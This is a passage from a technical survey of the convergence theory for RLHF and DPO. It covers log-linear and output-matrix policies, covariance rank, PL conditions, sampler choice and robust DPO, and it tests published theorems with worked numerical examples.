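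*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes full rank for KL-regularised preference learning, along with bounds on the first two derivatives of log π. For log-linear policies with bounded features, the derivative bounds hold automatically. For a given prompt, the gradient of log π is the feature vector minus its average, which *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls a "shifted" feature, and the Hessian is minus the feature covariance. Full rank doesn't follow from these bounds, because the covariance's smallest eigenvalue can still be zero.

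*Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) illustrates how full rank can improve a guarantee, though for controlling physical systems, not language models. If the Fisher matrix is positive definite at the optimal policy, the total loss grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of interactions. Otherwise, the prediction error may not be strongly convex near the optimum, and the guarantee weakens to growth like the square root of that number.

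### A covariance times an error

Let β = 1, so that θ* = w. The log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) is θ·ψ minus a constant for each prompt. The gradient of J is the average of ∇log π_θ times the reward minus the log-ratio, and constants drop out because ∇log π_θ averages to zero. This leaves

∇J = E[(ψ − E[ψ])·((θ* − θ)·ψ)] = F(θ)·(θ* − θ).

For other β, the gradient is β·F(θ)·(w/β − θ). The formula for free logits in the previous section is the special case with one indicator feature per response.

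Suppose now that the gradient vanishes at some θ. Multiplying it by θ* − θ gives

0 = (θ* − θ)·F(θ)·(θ* − θ),

and the right-hand side is the variance of (θ* − θ)·ψ under the policy, averaged over prompts. A variance is zero only if the quantity doesn't vary, so θ and θ* assign every response to a prompt the same score up to a constant. They therefore define the same policy, and θ is optimal. No step of this argument uses concavity. J isn't concave even with a single feature: the two-response example of the previous section is a log-linear policy, and its J curves upward at θ = −2.

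The argument does need the reward to be linear in the features. If r = θ*·ψ + e, with a remainder e that the features can't express, the gradient gains a term:

∇J = F(θ)·(θ* − θ) + Cov(ψ, e).

The gradient can now vanish because the two terms cancel. Take three responses with a single feature equal to −1, 0 and 1, reference probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and rewards (5, 0, 8). No linear function of the feature is higher at both −1 and 1 than at 0. At the reference policy the slope of J is −0.38, so gradient ascent with small steps lowers θ from there and settles near θ = −5, where J is 4.31. It never reaches the region near θ = 8, where J is 5.70.

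Nika and colleagues study the statistical side of the same failure. For a reward outside the linear class, fitting a reward model and then a policy adds a constant error that more data can't remove. For DPO the extra term is β·KL(π_θ*‖π*), where π_θ* is the best log-linear policy, and they conclude that tuning β can control it. By the gap identity from the section on policies, this term equals the amount by which π_θ* falls short of the best J. If θ stays in a fixed ball, no log-linear policy can put nearly all its probability on the top-scoring response, so the term approaches a positive constant as β goes to zero, which limits how much tuning β can reduce it.

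### From training prompts to new prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use the covariance formula to study how well a policy trained on n prompts performs on other prompts. They assume the true reward is known for every response to the training prompts, so their analysis excludes reward-model error. They set the KL weight to 1 by dividing the reward by β, and assume ‖θ*‖ ≤ D. With ‖w‖ = 1 and β = 0.1, D is therefore 10.

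On the ball of radius 3D they prove that J is smooth with constant

L = 24·D·C³ + C².

For C = D = 1 this is 25. Differentiating the covariance formula gives C²·(1 + 8DC), or 9, so the larger constant is valid but not tight. Neither constant depends on the number of responses or on the smallest reference probability, because π_ref is a factor of the policy and cancels in the log-ratio. As with free logits, a gradient step of size 1/L never increases the length of the error θ − θ*, so a run that starts within distance D of the origin stays in the ball without projection.

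**Full coverage.** If F(θ) has no eigenvalue below σ, their first theorem states that θ* is the only stationary point of the training objective in the ball, with probability at least 1 − ρ, once

n > (128·C⁴/σ²)·(log(1/ρ) + d·log(1296·D·C⁵/σ²)).

The eigenvalues of F add up to at most C², so σ is at most C²/d. With C = D = 1, d = 4,096 and the largest possible σ, the theorem requires about 200 trillion prompts for 95% confidence. Most of this requirement comes from the proof technique. The training covariance has full rank whenever the feature differences between responses to the same prompt span all d dimensions, and d + 1 suitably varied responses to a single prompt can be enough. This little data can recover θ* exactly because the rewards contain no noise, so training amounts to solving linear equations.

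Li and colleagues consider full feature coverage unrealistic and replace it with a weaker condition. Let F_S be the feature covariance over the training prompts. Every feature vector, including those of unseen prompts, must lie within distance ε_n of the column space of F_S, where ε_n shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The table lists the resulting bounds on the shortfall in J on new prompts, omitting logarithms.

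| Trained policy | Bound on the shortfall | Steps T that match the 1/√n term | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stationary point | n^(−1/2) | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) | n² | 1 million |
| Stochastic gradient ascent | T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) | n⁴ | 1 trillion |

Both algorithms return the iterate with the smallest full gradient rather than the last one, and finding the smallest-gradient iterate adds computation to the stochastic version.

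The slow rates in T come from two steps. Smoothness alone guarantees that gradient ascent reaches a gradient norm of order T^(−1/2), and a lemma based on Pinsker's inequality then bounds the difference in J by the square root of that norm. Li and colleagues correctly point out in a footnote that the PL inequality doesn't follow from every stationary point being optimal, although they call this property "sufficient" for PL where they mean "necessary". In the two-response example, the slope of J vanishes as θ goes to −∞ while J stays well below its maximum, so no single PL constant works on the whole line.

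Inside the ball, however, the covariance formula gives more than they use. A direction v is flat for the training objective exactly when v·ψ takes the same value for all responses to each training prompt, and this doesn't depend on θ. (Li and colleagues derive the same fact from the assumption that the features of all responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which is impossible with more than d responses. The variance argument makes that assumption unnecessary.) Let σ₊ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of F_S anywhere in the ball, and let u be the part of θ* − θ outside the flat directions. The gradient has length at least σ₊·‖u‖ and the training gap is at most ½·C²·‖u‖², so PL holds with

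μ = σ₊²/C².

Each step also shrinks u by a factor of at least 1 − σ₊/L, so convergence on the training prompts is linear. Li and colleagues' bounds also divide by the nonzero eigenvalues of F_S, so the faster rate requires no stronger condition on the covariance than their bounds do.

The rate in n is loose as well. At a stationary point of the training objective, θ* − θ lies entirely in the flat directions. By the feature-coverage condition, its product with any feature vector, seen or unseen, is then at most 4D·ε_n. The trained policy is therefore the exact Gibbs policy for a reward that is wrong by at most that amount, and the quadratic bound from the section on rewards gives

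shortfall ≤ 8·D²·ε_n².

With ε_n = 1/n, this is of order 1/n², far below 1/√n, and it holds with certainty. The coverage condition therefore already includes nearly all of the generalisation that the theorem derives from it.

The main issue is therefore whether the condition holds for language. It bounds the remainder for every possible response to every possible prompt, so a single direction missing from the training prompts can break it. The condition also applies to raw features. A coordinate that always equals 1 has no effect on the policy, but the covariance is zero in that direction, so the condition fails for every n. Subtracting each prompt's average feature vector fixes this. An average over prompts would be a more plausible requirement than a maximum, but it reintroduces a dependence on the dimension. For example, if each prompt reveals one of d directions, then after n prompts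 the expected share of new prompts in an unseen direction can be as large as about d/(e·n).

Li and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic problems with two responses per prompt. In the first, each prompt reveals one of 20 directions, one of which appears with a small probability p, and they counted how often n prompts revealed all 20. For p = 1%, about 300 prompts are enough 95% of the time, while the theorem would require about 2.5 billion. (Their formula for the smallest eigenvalue omits a square; the correct value is 0.42·p, not 1.30·p.) In the second, the features span 24 or 32 dimensions and n runs from 7 to 22. The measured shortfall fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n and also fell with more training steps.

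This is weak evidence for the rate, because 1/√n falls only by a factor of 1.8 over that range. With 32 dimensions and 22 prompts, at least ten dimensions are still uncovered, and some feature vector must have a remainder of 0.56 or more. The runs therefore don't show a remainder shrinking like 1/n.

All of this also takes exact averages over every possible response. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that can only sample from log-linear policies needs on the order of

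min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β))

samples in the worst case, where C_cov is the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and R_max the highest reward. For R_max = 1 the second term is 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

### Testing full rank on an output layer

A language model computes a hidden vector h from the text so far, multiplies it by an output matrix W with one row per token, and applies the softmax to the result. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) calls this the "linear softmax" parameterisation. Adding the same vector v to every row of W shifts every logit by v·h and leaves every probability unchanged. J is therefore flat in these directions, so the Fisher matrix of W has zero eigenvalues for any policy and any amount of data, and the full-rank assumption is false for every such model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and hidden vectors of length 4,096, W has about 205 million entries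 and at least 4,096 independent flat directions.

Fortunately the repair is easy. The gradient of a token's log-probability is (e − p)·hᵀ, where e has a 1 for the chosen token and zeros elsewhere, and p holds the token probabilities. The entries of e − p sum to zero, so plain gradient steps never change the sum of the rows of W. A proof only needs the smallest eigenvalue among changes whose rows sum to zero. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) does this for a softmax over a list of options: it bounds the curvature only in directions orthogonal to the all-ones vector. (Adam, the optimiser developers commonly use, rescales each entry separately and can drift along the flat directions, but this drift doesn't affect the policy.)

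The repaired constant can be positive only if the hidden vectors span their whole space, and even then it may be very small. For example, if some token has probability 10⁻¹⁰ in every context, the curvature along that token's row is at most about 10⁻¹⁰·‖h‖² per token of text.

The covariance also shrinks as the policy becomes deterministic. If one response has probability 1 − δ, every eigenvalue of the feature covariance for that prompt is at most 4·C²·δ. In the two-response example, the variance of the single feature is 0.25 at θ = 0, 0.0066 at θ = 5 and 0.000045 at the optimum, θ = 10. With a finite set of responses, no positive lower bound can hold for all θ, because a large enough θ makes almost any log-linear policy nearly deterministic. Gaussian policies with a fixed variance, which are common in robotics, don't have this problem.

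Confining θ to a ball of radius B does give a bound. No probability can then fall below e^(−2BC) times its reference value, so

F(θ) ≥ e^(−2BC)·F(0),

meaning that the variance in every direction is at least that fraction of its value under the reference policy. But Li and colleagues' ball has radius 3D. For C = ‖w‖ = 1 and β = 0.1 the radius is 30, and the guaranteed fraction is e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. Lowering β raises the required radius and makes the guarantee exponentially worse.

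Natural policy gradient removes F from the update, as it did for free logits. *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (Alfano and Rebeschini, 2022) proves that the method converges linearly even without a KL penalty, using step sizes that grow geometrically. When the learner has to estimate values from samples, the guarantee gains an error term that depends on the condition number of the feature covariance. A nearly singular covariance therefore no longer slows the exact method, but it can make the estimates worse.

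### Whole responses and single tokens

The log-probability that a model with a frozen backbone gives to a response is

log π_W(y|x) = Σ_t W[y_t]·h_t − Σ_t log Σ_v exp(W[v]·h_t),

where W[v] is the row for token v and h_t the hidden vector before token t. The first sum is linear in W, as in a log-linear policy. The second would be harmless if it were the same for all responses to a prompt, but from the second token on, h_t depends on the tokens already written. So the model is log-linear token by token and not, in general, over whole responses. Foster and colleagues' remark that the whole-response class captures frozen-backbone models is exact only for responses of one token. They also note the opposite problem: a policy that is log-linear over whole responses may have no explicit token-by-token form, even if its reference policy has one, so sampling from it can be hard.

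The two classes also respond differently to a reward. *Universal Reasoner* (2025) derives the optimal policy for a single token:

log π*(y_t | x, y_<t) = log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) + Q*(y_t | x, y_<t)/β − a constant.

Here Q* is a soft average of the final reward over all continuations. Suppose two-token texts have reward 1 if they read AB and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy gives each token probability ½. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the log-odds of starting with A by 0.62. Doubling the reward more than doubles this increase, to 1.43. A reward that is linear in whole-response features therefore doesn't produce token logits that are linear in the reward's weights. Those logits also need not be linear in the hidden vectors, although using a single matrix W would require this at every prefix.

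More importantly, the guarantee about stationary points doesn't carry over, even when W can represent the optimum. Suppose each text is two tokens long, each token is A or B, and the hidden vector has a single entry, which is 1 at the start, 5 after A, and 0 after B. The log-odds of A are θ times that entry. The reference policy has θ = −1, so it starts with A 27% of the time and almost always follows that A with B. The reward is 10 for AA, 0 for AB, and 3 for both texts that start with B. With β = 1, the Gibbs policy is exactly the policy with θ = 1.

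Gradient ascent from the reference policy moves θ the other way. Starting with A nearly always leads to AB, which is worse than starting with B, so the gradient makes A rarer. θ falls to about −4.0 and stops at a local maximum where J is 2.70, compared with 2.21 at the start and 4 at the optimum. Gradient ascent could not stop at such a local maximum if the policy class were log-linear over whole responses and contained the Gibbs policy.

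Some theory treats the token-by-token class directly. Foster and colleagues also assume that the optimal regularised value function is linear in the features at every token. Under this assumption, the running time of their method depends on how well the reference policy covers good tokens instead of whole good responses. If each of 100 tokens needs its probability doubled, the probability ratio to the reference policy is 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole response but 2 for each token. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies learning from example texts with the same kind of policy, which it calls "autoregressive linear models", and assumes a convex parameter set and norm bounds. It finds that ordinary next-token training can multiply the error of a misspecified class by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

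### The two KL directions in the output matrix

For a frozen backbone, KL(π_ref‖π_W) is convex in W for the same reason as with whole-response features. The divergence averages over texts drawn from the reference policy, so neither the texts nor their hidden vectors change with W, and it is again a linear function plus logarithms of sums of exponentials. Up to a constant, it is the usual next-token prediction loss on those texts. It is also smooth, with a smoothness constant L of at most 250 for 500 tokens with hidden vectors of length at most 1.

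KL(π_W‖π_ref) isn't convex over all matrices W. When the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, this divergence can't exceed log(1/p_min), and a convex function that is bounded above on an entire space must be constant. Convexity fails even for a single choice between two tokens. For a uniform reference and a logit difference z, the divergence is convex in z for |z| below about 1.54 and concave beyond, with a second derivative of −0.055 at z = 2. Longer texts add another source of curvature, because changing W also changes which prefixes the model writes.

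*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* adds a penalty in the convex direction of the KL divergence to its objective to obtain strong concavity. For an output matrix W, convexity alone isn't enough to give strong concavity, because adding the same vector to every row of W leaves KL(π_ref‖π_W) unchanged. The penalty is therefore strongly convex at best on a bounded set of matrices from which the flat directions have been removed.

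## Reward-fitting and DPO losses

Both ways of learning from recorded comparisons, reward fitting and DPO, minimise the average of the same logistic loss,

ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

where the margin m is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. A reward model's score is r(x,y). DPO's score is β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The function ℓ is convex and smooth in m, so everything depends on how the margin varies with the parameters.

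### Curvature falls as the margin grows

The slope of ℓ is −σ(−m) and its second derivative is σ(m)·σ(−m).

| Margin | Probability the model gives to the rater's choice | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.12 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 99.995% | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Suppose the reward is linear, r = w·φ(x,y), with fixed features φ of length at most 1. The margin is then m = w·Δφ, where Δφ is the difference between the two feature vectors. The loss is convex in w because it is a convex function of m, and m is linear in w. The Hessian of the average loss is the average of σ(m)·σ(−m)·ΔφΔφᵀ. Since σ(m)·σ(−m) is at most 1/4 and Δφ has length at most 2, the loss is smooth with constant L = 1 for every w. Nika and colleagues restrict w to a ball of radius F and give the constant 2e^(2F), which is valid but much larger than 1,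 reaching about 44,000 at F = 5.

The loss is not strongly convex over all w, because large weights produce large margins and the curvature vanishes. Inside the ball, no margin exceeds 2F, so the curvature of ℓ is at least

S = 1/(2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F)),

which is 0.105 for F = 1 and 0.000045 for F = 5. Even there, the loss curves in a direction v only if some recorded pair differs along v. If both responses in every pair are in the language of the prompt, for example, the data contain no information about the reward for switching languages, and the loss is flat in that weight. Strong convexity therefore holds on a bounded set, in the directions that the data cover.

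Both restrictions appear in a bound that Nika and colleagues take from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). With d features and n comparisons, the error of the fitted reward costs the final policy on the order of

Λ·√(d/(S²·n) + λF²).

Here λ is any positive number, and 1/Λ² is λ plus the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the average of ΔφΔφᵀ. The factor 1/S² is 91 for F = 1 and 485 million for F = 5. If even one direction is missing from the data, Λ is 1/√λ and the expression is at least F, however large n is. Nika and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for F ≥ 1. This assumption would also keep all margins within 1 and the curvature above 0.197, but S is defined without it.

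### Data without contradictions

Suppose ten raters compare the same two responses. If nine choose the first, the average loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, about 2.2. If all ten choose the first, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, so no minimiser exists.

The same happens with many different pairs if some w gives every preferred response the higher score, since doubling that w doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Such separable data need not reflect any real agreement, because when the vectors Δφ are linearly independent, some w gives every comparison a margin of exactly 1, whatever the raters chose. With 4,096 features, any 4,096 linearly independent comparisons are therefore separable, even if the labels are random.

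Under gradient descent, ‖w‖ then keeps growing, but ever more slowly. For a single comparison with one feature, Δφ = 1 and a step size of 1, the margin is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The model's confidence therefore depends on when training stops. Confining w to a ball restores a minimiser, but it lies on the boundary, where the gradient isn't zero. Adding a penalty of (c/2)·‖w‖² works better, because it adds curvature c in every direction, including those the data don't cover.

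### DPO with features of whole responses

For the log-linear policies of the previous section, the normaliser Z_θ(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels, so the DPO margin is

m = β·θ·Δψ.

DPO is then logistic regression, and its loss is convex in θ. The Hessian is β² times the average of σ(m)·σ(−m)·ΔψΔψᵀ, so the smoothness constant L is at most β² when the feature vectors have length at most 1.

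With w = β·θ, this is the reward-fitting loss. A gradient step of size 1/β² on θ is the same as a step of size 1 on w, so β does not affect the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy in w.

The substitution also shows that β does little to constrain the policy when raters are unanimous. The DPO loss contains no separate penalty for leaving the reference policy. With separable data, the margin m grows without limit at any β, and the log-ratio between the two responses, relative to the reference, is m/β. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means training has changed the odds between the responses by a factor of e⁵⁰. Only early stopping or a bound on θ then keeps the policy near the reference.

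### A convergence rate and its constants

Nika and colleagues analyse gradient descent on the DPO loss with θ confined to a ball of radius B. Their theorem bounds the squared error of θ after t steps, measured only in directions the data cover, by a constant times

(1/β)·(1 − β/n)^t.

With n = 60,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, each step reduces the bound by at least 1/600,000 of its current value, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 4.1 million steps, up to constants. Each step uses the full gradient and therefore requires a pass over the data, whereas DPO training usually stops after a few passes.

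The proof gives a smoothness constant of β²·exp(2β(B + J)), where J is β times the largest difference in reference log-probability within a pair. The true curvature never exceeds β². For βB = 1 and J = 0, the proof's constant is 7.4 times this simple bound, and the ratio grows exponentially with the size of the ball.

The other ingredient is a PL inequality, and its proof has a gap. The proof bounds the squared gradient from below by adding up the squared gradients of the individual comparisons, which omits the cross terms. These can be negative. If two raters disagree about the same pair, their gradients cancel at margin zero, which is the minimum, yet the proof gives a positive lower bound there. If that bound held, no minimiser could lie in the interior of the ball.

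The stated PL constant can also be too large. With F = 1 and two comparisons whose feature differences are (1, 0) and (−1, −0.001), the formula in the paper's parallel lemma for reward fitting gives 0.0011, but the constant can be at most 0.000125 at w = 0.

The factor β/n should also be corrected, to 1/n. The printed PL constant is proportional to β/n, but its derivation loses a factor β, so it should be proportional to β²/n. Dividing the corrected constant by the smoothness constant, which is proportional to β², gives 1/n. One gets the published β/n by dividing instead by the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is proportional to β. With 1/n, the example needs about 414,000 steps, ignoring the constants hidden in the O-notation. Including them raises this to about 77 billion for βB = 1, J = 0 and feature differences of length 1.

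A linear rate does hold, for a simpler reason. If training starts at θ = 0, every gradient step stays in the span of the feature differences, and so does the projection onto the ball. On that span the loss is strongly convex. Suppose that every Δψ has length 1 and that margins stay within 2. The condition number is then at most

(0.25/0.105)·(largest eigenvalue of Σ)/(smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ),

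where Σ now averages ΔψΔψᵀ. If the comparisons cover all directions equally, the two eigenvalues are the same, the condition number is 2.4, and 13 steps give a thousandfold reduction for any n. If 59,999 comparisons lie along one direction and the last is orthogonal to them, the ratio of eigenvalues is 59,999 and the guarantee rises to about a million steps. The number of comparisons therefore matters only through how unevenly they cover the features. A rate of 1 − c/n describes a dataset in which a single comparison is the only evidence about some direction, and it says little about ordinary training time.

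### Comparison with two-stage training

Nika and colleagues also compare DPO with the two-stage method, which fits a reward and then optimises the policy. Excluding the shortfall caused by the KL penalty itself, they bound the shortfall by a term of order √(d_R/n) for the two-stage method and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features and n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features for each, n = 60,000 and β = 0.1, these terms are 0.26 and 0.68, and DPO's is smaller only above about 410,000 comparisons. They conclude that two-stage training does better with few comparisons and DPO with many.

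This conclusion doesn't hold when the reward and the policy use the same features. The substitution w = βθ then makes the two fitting problems identical. If the balls also match, both methods give the same policy under exact optimisation, so their shortfalls are equal. The quadratic bound from the section on rewards gives two-stage training the rate d/(βn) too.

A difference remains when the reward has far fewer features than the policy. Two-stage training then estimates, say, 100 parameters from the comparisons, where DPO estimates 4,096. But its second stage maximises J, which isn't concave in θ. For a method resembling natural policy gradient, Nika and colleagues state a rate of e^(−t)/β, which omits a constant in the exponent. Their detailed theorem has e^(−C(t−1)) at the largest permitted step size, and C is about 2·10⁻⁵⁴ for two responses, β = 0.1 and B = 10.

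That theorem also assumes that the feature vectors of all responses to all training prompts are linearly independent. Even with only two possible responses per prompt, 60,000 prompts would require at least 120,000 features. Nika and colleagues nevertheless call the assumption unrestrictive, arguing that one can always choose another representation of the data.

### One output matrix, two normalisers

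If a language model's network is frozen and only its output matrix W is trained, the model is log-linear for each token but not for whole responses, so the DPO loss is no longer convex. The log-probability of a response is a linear function of W minus one log-normaliser per token. This makes it concave in W, so the margin between two responses is a difference of two concave functions.

The preferred response causes no trouble, since ℓ is convex and decreasing, and such a function of a concave function is convex. The rejected response enters with the opposite sign. The normalisers of the two responses cancel up to the first token where the texts differ, but not in general after it. The Hessian for one comparison is

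σ(m)·σ(−m)·∇m∇mᵀ + β·σ(−m)·(C_w − C_l),

where C_w and C_l are the Hessians of the summed log-normalisers along the preferred and the rejected response. The first term gives upward curvature in a single direction. With 60,000 comparisons, these terms cover at most 60,000 directions out of the roughly 205 million entries of W in the earlier example. In the remaining directions only C_w − C_l counts, and the loss can curve downward where the model is less certain of the next token in the rejected text than in the preferred one.

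The loss remains smooth. For two 500-token responses, hidden vectors of length at most 1 and β = 0.1, the smoothness constant L is at most about 5,000, and the downward curvature is at most 25.

A small example shows that non-convexity can affect where DPO training ends. Texts have two tokens, each A or B, and the log-odds of A are θh, where the hidden value h is 0 for the first token, 1 after A and 5 after B. Raters prefer AA to BA, β is 0.1, and the reference policy has θ = 1. Gradient descent with small steps from there raises θ. The probability of the second token approaches 1 in both texts, so the margin never exceeds 0.031 and the loss stays above 0.678, compared with 0.693 at the start. At θ = −10, the loss is 0.018. A peak in the loss near θ = 0.5 separates the two regions, which would be impossible if the loss were convex in θ.

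At θ = −10 the loss is low, but the preferred text AA has probability 0.00002, compared with 0.37 under the reference policy. BA has become even rarer, and the model writes AB and BB instead. If the reference policy has θ = 0, gradient descent starting there decreases θ, and the probability of AA falls from 25% towards zero while the loss improves. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can improve even when both responses lose probability.

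Convexity wouldn't prevent the preferred response's probability from falling. For example, a whole-response log-linear policy could have a uniform reference and a single feature, equal to 1 for the preferred response, 0 for the rejected one and 2 for a third that nobody compared. The loss is convex in θ, and minimising it raises θ. At θ = 5, the preferred response has a probability of 0.7%, and the third has nearly all the rest. Some variants of DPO add an imitation loss, such as −log π(y_w|x), which penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability. In the two-token example, this term makes the total loss rise again as θ goes to −∞.

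The DPO loss and J can have opposite shapes in the same variable. The table assumes β ≤ 1 and features of length at most 1.

| Variable | J | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of responses | Strongly concave, not smooth | Neither convex nor concave, not smooth |
| One logit per response | Not concave | Convex, L = β²/2 |
| Weights on whole-response features | Not concave in general | Convex, L ≤ β² |
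| Output matrix, token by token | Not concave | Not convex in general, but smooth |

The entry for probabilities follows from writing the loss as log(1 + (k·π(y_l)/π(y_w))^β), where k is the ratio of the reference probabilities, π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l). The loss is convex in the preferred response's probability and concave in the rejected one's. Nika and colleagues prove that its gradient and Hessian are unbounded.

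### Choosing which pairs to compare

In online DPO, the learner generates new pairs during training and can choose how to draw them. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how this choice affects convergence, assuming one logit per response, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. The gradient ignores that the sampler may depend on the policy. They measure error as the largest difference, over all pairs of responses, between the true reward gap and the gap implied by the policy.

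| Sampler | Bound on the error after T steps | Steps to 0.001 | Steps to 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all responses | 0.588^T | 14 | 53 |
| Mixture based on the true rewards | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 4 | 6 |
| Mixture based on the current policy | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 4 | 6 |

Convergence is quadratic with either mixture, so each step roughly squares the error. Shi and colleagues also give a three-response problem on which uniform sampling converges only linearly near the solution.

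The curvature of ℓ explains the difference. Under uniform sampling, pairs with a large reward gap have a small curvature, so their errors shrink more slowly than those of closely matched pairs. The mixtures compensate by drawing each pair with a weight of

2 + e^m + e^(−m) = 1/(σ(m)·σ(−m)),

the inverse of the curvature. The constant 2 corresponds to uniform sampling. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response from a distribution that favours high scores and the other from one that favours low scores. With these weights, the Hessian is the same in every direction that affects the policy. If the margins come from the current policy, a gradient step of the right size is then a step of Newton's method, which is known for quadratic convergence near a solution.

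The theorems cover rewards between 0 and 1, which keep the required margins small and so favour uniform sampling. If two responses instead have a reward gap of 10 and start from equal scores, the same update rules bring the margin to within 0.01 of its target in 11 steps with the policy-based mixture and about 25,000 steps with uniform sampling.

Shi and colleagues bound the shortfall in J by an average of the pairwise errors. The quadratic bound from the section on rewards is stronger for small errors. If no pairwise error exceeds D, the implied reward has a variance of at most D²/4, and the shortfall is at most D²/(8β), which is 0.000125 for D = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

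None of these rates depends on the number of responses, whereas the guarantee for policy gradient with free logits becomes vacuous as that number grows. The rates avoid this dependence because the samplers compare every response often enough to correct its logit, even when the policy gives it a very low probability. For language models, however, sampling texts uniformly would produce almost only gibberish.

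The result also changes when gradients are noisy. If the noise scale σ is below 1/576, both mixtures reach a root-mean-square error of 14σ after about log(1/σ) steps, though the policy-based one must discard some pairs with large margins. Shi and colleagues give no such guarantee for uniform sampling, but they also leave a lower bound for it as an open problem. The quadratic advantage is therefore proved only for exact gradients, although the mixtures still did better than uniform sampling in their simulations with noise.

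The practical version draws half of the mixture from the current policy instead of the uniform distribution. For the other half, it combines the logits of the current and reference models, so that one response amplifies the changes made in training and the other partly reverses them. Shi and colleagues trained language models for three rounds on two datasets. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each model beat the reference model, averaged over three runs.

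| Method | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs from the reference model | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| DPO on pairs from the current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One response from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO comes from using fresh responses. The mixed sampler beats the best alternative by 2.0 points on the first dataset and by 0.9 on the second, where its standard deviation across runs is 1.7. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also scored the results, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test on open benchmarks. The experiment supports the sampler as a heuristic, but it doesn't test the convergence rates, which concern exact gradients and free logits.

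### Robust DPO and the price of strong convexity

Some results need strong convexity. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) address the problem that future users' preferences may differ from the raters'. They minimise the worst DPO loss over all data distributions P within a distance ρ of the original distribution P₀. One version measures distance by KL(P‖P₀). The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

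The theory assumes whole-response log-linear policies with θ in a ball. It also requires that, for every distribution in the set, the average of ΔψΔψᵀ has no eigenvalue below some λ > 0. The loss under each distribution is then strongly convex, and so is the maximum of these losses. Xu and colleagues derive an error in θ of order n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as many comparisons. Such a rate arises when sampling noise changes the loss by about n^(−1/2), because strong convexity bounds the squared distance to the minimiser by the excess loss. For ordinary DPO, Nika and colleagues use an error of order n^(−1/2) in the covered directions, where halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

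The coverage assumption is stricter than it looks, because the worst-case distribution can remove data. Suppose a fraction p of comparisons provide all the information about some direction. Dropping them produces a KL divergence of only −log(1 − p). At ρ = 0.1, the assumption fails if any direction depends on fewer than 9.5% of the comparisons. If each comparison informs just one of 4,096 directions, ρ must be below about 0.00024, which allows only a small shift in preferences.

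The strong-convexity constant is also small. For β = 0.1, a ball of radius 10 and equal reference probabilities within each pair, margins can reach 2, so the guaranteed curvature is β²·0.105·λ. The eigenvalues sum to at most 4, so with 4,096 features λ is at most about 0.001 and the constant at most about 10⁻⁶. An excess loss of 1/√60,000 would then allow an error of about 90 in θ, although no two points in the ball are more than 20 apart.

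Xu and colleagues remark that their analysis extends to neural policies, assuming twice differentiability and smoothness. Those assumptions don't imply the strong convexity that the proof uses, since the DPO loss as a function of a trained output matrix is smooth but not convex. Their experiments use approximate algorithms on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They report that both robust versions outperform ordinary DPO when the evaluation rewards differ from the training rewards. This is evidence for the method under the shifts they tested, whether or not the coverage assumption holds.

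## A convergence theorem for online alignment, checked with numbers

The DPO losses in the previous section use comparisons that stay the same when θ changes. In online DPO, the policy being trained generates the new pairs, so they depend on θ, but the gradient omits this dependence. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) includes it in the objective. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu, Aggarwal and Chen, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, August 2026) gives convergence theorems for the method, with explicit constants that let us calculate what the theorems require.

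### A reward problem around a policy problem

Online alignment goes round a loop. Developers fit a reward to comparisons, train a policy on that reward, collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, and fit the reward again. The data for the reward therefore depend on the reward. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, wrote this as a problem with two levels:

- upper level: choose the reward r with the lowest average loss ℓ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) on pairs of responses drawn from π_r;
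- lower level: π_r is the best policy for r.

Ding and colleagues add the KL penalty at the lower level, which makes π_r the Gibbs policy for r.

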